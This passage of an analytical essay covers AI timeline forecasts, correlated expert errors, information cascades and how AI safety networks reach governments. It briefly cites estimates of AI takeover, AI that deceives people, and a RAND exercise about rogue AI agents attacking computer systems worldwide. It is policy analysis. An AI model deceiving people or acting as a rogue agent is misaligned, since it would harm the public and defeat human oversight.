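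A forecast like this looks precise but depends on a few uncertain numbers, as did Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast based on comparisons between computers and brains. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, which a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap chips would become. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates produce gains of 3.7 times and 243 times, so this error outweighed her accuracy on the other two inputs.

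The largest revision came in November. In its study, METR had attributed perhaps 80% of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo's had been the end of 2028, roughly what he told the Senate six weeks earlier.

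The new date depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate. According to Infobae, METR warns that its index covers easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24.

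I don't think so many revisions make the forecasts worthless, as some people claim. Forecasters ought to change their minds when the evidence changes. It would look worse if they always moved in the same direction, because they should then have moved further the first time. This team moved its forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. But an official who had planned in January around Lifland's forecast of 2032 would have had to redo the work twice by Christmas. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people who changed their forecasts because of METR's report should have done so months before, when the companies were already describing the acceleration. He also thinks some have now moved too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

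### Capability trends and politics

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) offers an explanation for this mixed record. "Alpha" is an investor's term for returns above the market's, and here it means an edge over other forecasters. Nardo argues that the well-known AI forecasters got their edge by taking straight lines on graphs seriously when the results sounded like science fiction. This worked while the main uncertainty was what AI would be able to do. Since Claude Mythos appeared in the spring of 2026, more has depended on questions that forecasters can't answer by extending a graph of AI capabilities, such as who influences President Trump's views on AI, whether the United States and China will negotiate, and whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

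The records above mostly support this, but Kokotajlo foresaw the political fight over chips and was wrong about several things that weren't political. Epoch AI may have a more accurate explanation, which is that forecasters do well where they have plenty of good data to extend. AI companies publish test scores with every new model, but nobody has a comparable series of data on the Chinese government's intentions.

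Nardo also argues that forecasts are becoming less precise, because *AI 2027* came with broad ranges of dates despite looking only two years ahead, while the 2021 essay told a single story covering five years. This argument is less convincing, since a forecaster who gives a wide range may be better calibrated than one who doesn't, and *AI 2027* made far more numerical predictions that could prove wrong.

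The AI Futures Project largely leaves politics out of its forecasts, which since August have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible way to give a government the baseline it needs to decide whether to intervene, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments or companies slow AI down substantially and a superhuman AI researcher doesn't arrive in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

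Superforecasters have a good record in geopolitics, but in Todd's comparison they were among the worst at predicting AI itself. That weakness also affects political forecasts, because how Congress reacts to AI in 2028 will depend partly on what AI can do by then. Nobody yet has a long record of predicting both AI and politics.

### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

Many people in the network state a probability that AI will kill everyone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should ignore these numbers. They published the piece in 2024 and republished it in 2026 because such numbers had become prominent in public debate.

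Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. She could use past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. But AI has never caused an extinction, and substitutes such as the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species are weak evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it. She could instead deduce the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can partly do this for asteroids, which obey known physical laws, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor say may be only a guess expressed as a number.

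A good forecasting record doesn't make someone's estimate of extinction risk reliable, because no possible outcome would test that estimate well. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 10%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, both excellent, and survival was only 1.1 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters debated such risks for months, with rewards for persuading one another. The experts began with much higher estimates of the risk from AI, and the two groups did not converge.

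Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from publishing their models' weights would burden some of its citizens, and it should give them a better reason than a forecaster's 10% estimate. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

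The usual reply is that officials must act under uncertainty anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an extinction risk, it may be too late. An official who does nothing because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were small, which is also a guess. Officials may not need an exact figure either. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%, so they can approve it without deciding whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

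This reply works for cheap precautions, but the same arithmetic would justify a large budget for defence against alien invasion if someone claimed its probability was above 0.1%. The official therefore still needs a reason to believe the risk is more than negligible, which has to come from an explanation of how a catastrophe could happen and from evidence such as how models behave in tests. Once she has those, the forecaster's number adds little. Mowshowitz's advice on dates suggests a way to plan without that number. He wants plans that would work if superintelligence came in 2027 and would not collapse if it came later.

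### The forecasters nobody remembers

People seldom remember forecasters who were wrong. If 200 people had published detailed stories about AI in 2021, and each had a 1% chance of looking prescient by luck, about two of them would look prescient today. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay became famous because it came true, so it probably overstates his skill. *AI 2027* is better evidence in this respect, because he was already well known when he published it, and many people would have pointed it out if it had failed.

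People also easily forget the forecasters who expected too much progress. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected human-level AI by now. He correctly called them a clear minority compared with those who had dismissed the idea for years, but anyone who remembers only the dismissive majority will conclude that the boldest forecaster is always right.

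Publishing every forecast with its result keeps readers from judging forecasters by their successes alone. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has done this since 2018. Of its 69 graded forecasts, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. These totals don't account for how difficult the predictions were, but few people in the network have published as complete a record.

### Which claims have earned trust

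Forecasts that a measured trend in AI capabilities will continue for another year or so have earned the most trust. Officials can reasonably act on them, but should prepare for faster progress than forecast and ask which tasks the trend covers. Redwood Research's staff, who follow these measurements very closely, had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, they report that it was about 20 times as long.

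Forecasts of when AI will automate its own research deserve some weight, because the people who make them foresaw earlier stages in roughly the right order. But the forecast dates have shifted by years within a few months, so a government would be unwise to build a policy that works only if a particular date is correct.

These forecasters have not earned any special trust on what voters, Congress or the Chinese government will do. A senator who wants to know how Beijing will respond to American AI would do better to ask someone who has studied the Chinese government for twenty years, even if that person didn't predict ChatGPT. No one has earned special trust on the probability of extinction either. If a forecaster tells her that it is 10%, she should ask how extinction would happen and judge the explanation.

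## Whether trust within a group improves or distorts its judgement

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026, and mostly on the same questions. This undermines the usual reason for consulting several of them, which is that their mistakes cancel out. If one forecaster dates a milestone two years too early and another two years too late, their average is right, but if both are two years late, the average is too. Trust lets both good evidence and mistakes spread quickly through a group.

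### What ten agreeing experts are worth

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity, such as the year in which AI will automate AI research. Each one's error has variance s², which is the average squared error if she is early as often as late. The errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. If r is 0, one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and if r is 1, they always make the same error. To find the variance of the average, add n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by n². The result is

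s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Only the second part shrinks as more people join. With ten forecasters and r = 0.6, the variance is s²(0.6 + 0.04) = 0.64s². A single forecaster has a variance of s², so these ten are equivalent to 1/0.64, or about 1.6, independent forecasters.

| Correlation between errors | Ten forecasters are worth | A thousand are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
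| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. One cause of dependence is shared information, which Clemen (1987) studied in *Combining Overlapping Information*.

Many AI forecasters start from METR's time horizon, and some put different numbers into the same forecasting model, so their forecasts share any flaws in either. Friends also read the same posts, hear the same rumours and find the same objections convincing, so they are likely to overlook the same things.

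Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were adjusting to one another's forecasts as if they were independent, when nearly all of them went back to the same ten or so people. Clarke's follow-up survey, *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), asked 91 users of two online forums whose views on the subject they relied on most. The most common answer was their own. This is mildly reassuring, but anyone could respond, and people who thought the arguments through themselves may still have taken all their inputs from the same ten people.

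An official who meets ten experts one after another can't tell whether they reached their views separately, because the meetings might sound the same either way. Suppose she starts at even odds that AI research will soon be automated, and thinks each expert who expects this should double the odds. If all ten expect it and reached their views separately, she should end at 1,024 to 1, which is near certainty. If all ten rely on a single METR study, she should end at about 2 to 1.

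Agreement alone doesn't show that experts have copied one another, because ten people who are all right will also agree. The correlation that matters is between their errors, which can be seen only once the outcomes are known. The recent underestimates suggest that this correlation is high for questions about the pace of AI progress, but one run of surprises is too little evidence to estimate its size.

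By the same arithmetic, adding one outsider can help more than adding many insiders. Suppose an equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to the group's joins the ten forecasters with r = 0.6. If the official gives the newcomer a weight of 39% and the group's average 61%, the eleven are worth about 2.6 independent forecasters. Adding a thousand more insiders instead would not raise the total above 1.7. Even a newcomer with twice the error variance would bring it to about 2.1, with a weight of 24%. It is hard, though, to find someone who knows enough about AI to be useful and hasn't read all the same things as the group.

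### Following the people ahead

People can also make the same mistake when each of them reasons well. In an information cascade, people see what others chose and sensibly follow them, ignoring their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn and can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

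Suppose several analysts decide in turn whether to advise preparing for automated AI research within two years. At the outset, yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each analyst has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

1. Ann has only her own evidence. It favours preparing, so she advises that.
2. Bob can infer what Ann's evidence was. If his agrees, he gives the same advice. If it points the other way, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
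3. Carol sees that both have advised preparing. Ann's evidence must have favoured it, and Bob's probably did. Even if Carol's own evidence points the other way, she works out a 57% chance that preparing is right, and joins them.
4. Dan learns nothing from Carol, because she would have given the same advice whatever her evidence was. He is in the same position as she was and does the same, as does everyone after him.

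Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives a long line of such analysts about a 25% chance of settling on the wrong answer. That is only slightly better than one analyst working alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time. If 25 analysts voted separately and the majority decided, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The line does worse because nearly all of its members' evidence stays private after the first few choices.

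Information cascades also happen outside models. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues describe research on patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

Cascades are also fragile. Carol was only 57% sure, so modest public evidence could have changed her mind and everybody else's at once. People rushed to earlier dates after METR's November study of Anthropic, as they would if a cascade were breaking. But people should also change their dates when they get good new evidence, so we can't diagnose a cascade from the rush alone.

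In the 1992 model, groups can go wrong because people see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. If each person can also see her predecessors' evidence, the group keeps learning and eventually gets the right answer. Forecasters who publish their models and argue about the inputs, as the AI Futures Project does, are therefore better placed to reach the right answer than a minister whose staff tell her only that "the experts now expect 2027". METR's readers were in between, because they could see its method but not the material that Anthropic had blacked out.

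Ann, Bob and Carol all wanted to be right and didn't mind disagreeing, but friends may be reluctant to disagree. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) uses a computer model of scientists who learn from one another and also want to conform. The wish to conform mostly made the group less successful, and in some networks it left the scientists permanently split in what they believed and did.

### How many people should talk to each other

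In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman asks whether a research community can share its results too widely. He gives the example of four medical researchers with a new treatment and an old one they understand. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment she thinks is better. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who try it both get mildly discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening.

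If all four share their results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them tries the new treatment again, so they never discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, she would still have been at about 56% and would have run another experiment.

Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Researchers arranged in a circle, who heard only from their two neighbours, found the better treatment most often. Groups in which everyone heard from everyone else found it least often but reached it much faster. He also tried every possible network of three to six people. Four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two, while the five fastest had nearly every possible link.

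*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that researchers linked in a circle do better than a fully linked group only when the problem is very hard. Zollman's simulations had ten researchers, each running 1,000 trials a round, and compared an old treatment that worked 50% of the time with a new one that worked 50.1% of the time. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time instead, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points, and at 52.5% and above it vanished. Larger groups also benefited less from the circle. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the circle was right 100% of the time and the fully linked group 99.12%, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds and the fully linked group 20, a delay few governments would accept for such a small gain in accuracy.

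Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies for hard problems. A group can include some stubborn or curious people who keep testing the unpopular option, or it can demand more data before anyone settles on an answer. Both remedies let members see all the evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite research finding that well-connected groups do better when some members only want to push everyone towards their own view. This is relevant to AI, where companies have billions of dollars at stake.

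Some of the AI network's questions are probably hard enough for Zollman's result to apply. For example, few people study whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion, they have little data, and the competing theories make similar predictions for the next year. However, the researchers in his model went wrong because they stopped producing the evidence that could have corrected them, and Zollman notes that passive observers would keep receiving it. Forecasters are mostly passive observers, since AI companies release new models regardless of forecasts.

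The danger is greater when the network decides what to measure. If its members agreed that software tasks were the best guide to AI progress, few people would build tests of anything else, and evidence against that view might never appear. This is partly why METR's new tests of judgement are valuable.

### Teams that beat individuals

In the best experiments on the subject, however, forecasters did better in teams than alone. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, began a forecasting tournament between five university groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winner, the Good Judgment Project, ran on its own forecasters. Over two years, the participants gave probabilities for 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012.

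In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. The project also ran a prediction market, in which people trade on the outcomes. In the second year, the teams had at most 15 members, and the 60 best forecasters from the first year, the original superforecasters, formed five elite teams of 12.

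Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The table halves their figures, so always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores the usual 0.25. The table covers only questions that stayed open for at least a month. Apart from the superforecasters, it includes only people who did not receive the project's training in probability.

| How people worked | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
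|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.155 |
| Year 1, alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.21 | 0.195 | 0.15 |
| Year 1, in teams | 0.21 | 0.165 | 0.11 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Year 2, in teams | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Year 2, in superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Mellers and colleagues assigned people at random, so the ordinary teams' advantage can't come from better forecasters having joined them. In the first year, that advantage grew from about 5% in a question's first week to nearly 30% in its last. This would make sense if teammates help mainly by passing on news as it arrives.

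The organisers taught the teams to hold one another to high standards of evidence, explain their forecasts and criticise constructively. Members shared articles and debated their reasons, and those who commented more were somewhat more accurate, although the correlation was only about 0.2. Each member entered a separate probability and was scored individually. The website didn't routinely display teammates' forecasts, so members could form a view before learning what the others thought.

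These scores measure individuals, and a person can improve by borrowing from better-informed teammates without adding anything to what the group knows. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, but beat the combined forecast of the crowd by only about 10%. This is probably because teammates who persuade one another become more alike as well as more accurate, so averaging their forecasts gains less. Prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%.

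The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret, because Mellers and colleagues chose them for their results. They also put in much more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with about 1.6 for ordinary team members. Talent, effort and good teammates presumably all contributed. In AI Impacts' ranking of factors correlated with successful forecasting, teamwork comes fourth, behind past performance in the same field, frequent updating and time spent deliberating.

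Teams can also be wrong together. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the 0-to-1 scale, about the same as forecasting 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, scoring about 0.66, equivalent to 19%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one question, and low estimates for rare events are usually wise.

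The AI network gets feedback more slowly than these teams did. The project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so people soon learned when they were wrong, but a forecast about 2030 can't be checked for years. These teams also began as random groups of people from many fields. Their errors were probably less correlated at the start than those of AI forecasters who already share offices and funders, so the teams had more to gain from talking.

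### The MIT panel

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another without knowing who said what. They answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study run partly from MIT, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. It held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

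The experts rated 24 risks, though each person rated only those she knew about. For each risk they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would take practical, affordable precautions.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new precautions were taken. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as AI that deceives people or helps design weapons, and 21% for people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, both fell to about 12%. The estimate for competition between developers fell more sharply, from about 17% to 7%, but no risk fell below 5%.

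Those figures are less alarming than they seem, because a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a very large hurricane can cost that much. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths rather than one million have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the probability of a catastrophe by 2030. The panel members were also specialists in AI risk rather than people with forecasting records, and some had nominated themselves.

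After three rounds the experts still disagreed a good deal. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus if over 60% of experts chose the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median answer was that some group, such as AI users, was extremely vulnerable to a risk, but 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". They also differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. When they were asked for their top three worries, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 27% of them picked.

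The panel's disagreement is a good sign for the method, since people under strong pressure to conform would presumably have agreed more. Anonymity stops a junior researcher from deferring to a famous professor, but it can't undo the effect of years of reading the same papers. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to nominate colleagues, which probably made the panel more alike. If its members' errors had an average correlation of only 0.2, all 272 would be about as informative as five independent experts. The published margin for dangerous capabilities, 17% to 26%, doesn't account for any such correlation. It describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not how close that average is to the truth.

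### Speed and independence

Keeping the MIT panel's experts independent slowed the study. They gave their first ratings in September 2025, and the study came out the following June. By then Anthropic had unveiled Claude Mythos, so the figures for cyberattacks came from people who had not seen the most important new evidence. A forecaster who phones three friends can get an answer the same day, but the friends may all be relying on the same report.

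Zollman thought that whether speed or reliability matters more depends on the circumstances. If a tester warns that a new model can break into hospital computers, the company loses little by holding the model back for a week while a separate team repeats the test, and it can easily end the delay if the tester was wrong. A law that fixes licensing rules for the next decade is much harder to reverse, and legislators have time to wait for a slower, more independent check.

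Groups can also get some of the benefit of independence in minutes. Before a call's discussion starts, each person can send a probability to an organiser, who then shows everyone the full set. This reproduces the first round of a Delphi study without taking three months. During the call, people can say where their views came from, as Clarke recommended. Saying "I got this from METR" takes seconds and stops an official from counting the same study ten times. People should pass on the evidence itself wherever they can, because otherwise the next person is in Carol's position.

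Larger organisations can pay one or two people to keep working on the explanation everyone else has dropped, in line with Rosenstock and colleagues' advice. They can also record and score everyone's forecasts, as the Good Judgment Project did. After a year or two of short-term questions, they could calculate how often their experts' errors went in the same direction, estimate r, and work out roughly how many independent opinions they were getting.

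## How networks influence governments

Expert judgement affects policy only when an official acts on it. Members of trusted networks try to make this happen by taking jobs in government, advising ministers privately, writing scenarios, testifying to legislators and publishing proposals.

| Effect | Meaning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An official meets, reads or employs the expert | Staff lists, witness lists, diaries |
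| Attention | The official spends time on the expert's subject | Speeches, questions, hearings |
| Wording | The expert's language or proposal enters an official text | Drafts compared with final versions |
| Decision | The government does something it would not otherwise have done | A reason to think officials would have chosen differently without the expert |

An expert can have access to officials without influencing what they do, but people often call her influential because of the access alone. An official can meet her every week, share her worries and even use her phrases without changing his plans.

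### People placed in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, trains people who know about AI or biotechnology and pays them while they work in government offices or think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for government staff. Politico's 2023 investigation of the programme, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found Horizon fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI.

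Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for congressional foreign policy experts through a foundation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors, and Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies.

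Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although the document also said that it valued ideological diversity. The senators' offices mostly played down the fellows' role. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law about computer chips and research.

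Politico showed that the fellows had excellent access, but it didn't identify a clause or vote that any of them had changed. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan, the policy critics feared most.

TechCongress, an older fellowship programme, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One fellow, Victoria Houed, helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, and another helped draft proposals for renewing a multibillion-dollar research programme for small businesses. Fellows evidently shape the wording of official texts. But Houed said she had learned that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority matter more in Congress than good ideas.

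Horizon has grown a good deal since 2023. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice to students, it has more than 100 fellows and alumni, and over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs. Host offices supervise and direct the fellows' work. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) describes a faster programme for which Horizon was also recruiting in July 2026. The programme sends experienced people to executive branch offices as soon as possible, on salaries that start at $170,000, or $250,000 for the most senior.

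Horizon no longer depends on a single funder, although it still has a dominant one. Tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest donor, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million, or 39% of the total. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money also supports Coefficient Giving.

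Nobody has measured how much the fellows change policy. For *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a report that recommends Horizon to donors, Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows, all of whom planned to stay in public service. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the programme's effect even on fellows' careers. Comparing senators who have fellows with senators who don't would be misleading, because a senator who asks for an AI fellow probably cares about AI already.

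Horizon's matching process offers a better comparison. Most fellows receive several offers and accept only one, so some offices that want a fellow don't get one. A researcher could check whether the offices that got a fellow introduced more or different AI bills over the next two years than the offices that didn't. Fellows don't choose offices at random, but both groups of offices wanted a fellow.

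Fellows placed in congressional offices probably have some influence. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* that, as of October 2026, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first such staffer. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer in *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that congressional staff come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given no other direction. A fellow in such an office could decide a great deal because nobody else there could easily correct her. This supports both Horizon's argument that Congress needs the help and critics' demands to know who is paying for it.

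### Paul Christiano's three roles

Some members of the network have held official posts. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which made ChatGPT possible. He founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later grew. In April 2024 the commerce secretary made him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He stayed on under President Trump, whose administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

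On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards. He also sits on the foundation's committee that oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He called these figures subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify. In public lectures that autumn, he said that developing AI as fast as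 possible would make an AI takeover about as likely as not.

He was still an adviser to the government centre when he gave those lectures. He therefore advises an agency that tests AI companies' models while helping to oversee one of those companies, which gives him rare access to both sides and an obvious potential conflict of interest. No public evidence connects him to a particular government decision, but government staff seldom publish who persuaded whom, so the lack of evidence may not reflect how much he achieved. His career shows that access can survive a change of president, even when the new administration removes "safety" from the agency's name.

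### Private advice in France

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, or CeSIA, which advises the French government and international bodies. He estimates that outsiders never see about 70% of its work, which consists of memos and letters that it writes for one policymaker at a time. He has described three ways to conduct a meeting with an official:

- With the "bazooka", the visitor brings a prepared message and delivers all of it, as if she will never get another chance.
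- As a useful assistant, she asks what the official is working on that month, sends a short note about it and perhaps introduces someone who can help.
- As a trusted adviser, she waits for the official to call with a question, and can then say much more plainly what worries her.

Segerie began with the bazooka approach and now mostly prefers the other two. A campaigner who annoys one member of parliament can try hundreds of others, but Segerie thinks only three or four people in the French executive may matter for AI policy, and they all know one another. France's parliament also has less to decide, because the main AI law comes from the European Union. Segerie's view is close to Konrad Seifert's advice on working with diplomats.

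A useful assistant often makes a measure safe for officials to support. CeSIA might point out that another official document already contains the same language, so nobody can attack the minister for inventing it. It also commissioned an opinion poll in which French people favoured red lines for AI by nine to one. Segerie can show that result to a political adviser who likes the idea but fears the reaction.

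CeSIA's best documented success concerns the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 group of rich democracies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the initiative's reporting framework, a list of questions that AI companies answer in public. Segerie says CeSIA got the OECD to add questions about protecting whistleblowers and about the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. Because this claim is about wording, anyone with the drafts could check it. He also says officials would have accepted such additions but had not yet considered them. An adviser can make a real difference in such cases.

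The practical effect is probably modest. The framework is voluntary, and a company can give a vague answer or decline to take part. A new question about whistleblower policies puts some pressure on a company that has none, because others can see that it didn't answer, but it doesn't oblige the company to adopt one. Evidence of a larger effect would be companies that changed their practice before they answered.

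Segerie originally listed these amendments alongside many achievements in AI governance by people working out of public view. A reader who works closely with French policymakers objected that CeSIA was unlikely to have produced those achievements. Segerie agreed that CeSIA had not been in the room for the vast majority of them and edited the text to say so. He claims concrete credit only for a few things that people can check now or will be able to check soon, including the Hiroshima amendments and part of a UNESCO draft on red lines.

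The same reader argued more generally that few people find out when a private adviser gives poor advice, whereas a failed public campaign draws criticism and damages the organisation's reputation. Poor advice may also make an official less willing to listen to anyone else who works on the subject. An adviser who wants to be invited back also has a reason to avoid unwelcome news. The reader suggested that advisers should openly explain what they believe and why, so that officials trust their reasoning rather than their willingness to provide political cover.

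Segerie acknowledges some of these risks. He thinks an adviser who never says what she believes becomes a sycophant, and he admits that an election can remove all her contacts in a day. He also reports that American opposition, which even a perfectly briefed French official can do little about, has repeatedly been the main obstacle in international talks on AI.

### Scenarios and exercises

A scenario can reach people whom advisers can't get a meeting with. In May 2025, about a month after "AI 2027" was published, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue if the United States paused.

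Some people in AI policy considered this a complete failure for "AI 2027". They argued that readers who think the choice is between pausing and beating China will always reject the pause. Others considered it a remarkable success. American officials had been talking about a race with China for years before the scenario was published, so they thought it significant that a vice president would treat a pause as a serious question at all. In one of the scenario's two endings, fear of a Chinese rival stops American leaders from slowing down, so Vance had at least understood the problem it describes.

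The scenario clearly got Vance's attention, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision. Its later accuracy is a separate question, since he read it before anyone could know how accurate it would be.

Exercises get officials more involved, because they have to decide what they would do. The research organisation RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one exercise, which was run four times. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to agree on a recommendation.

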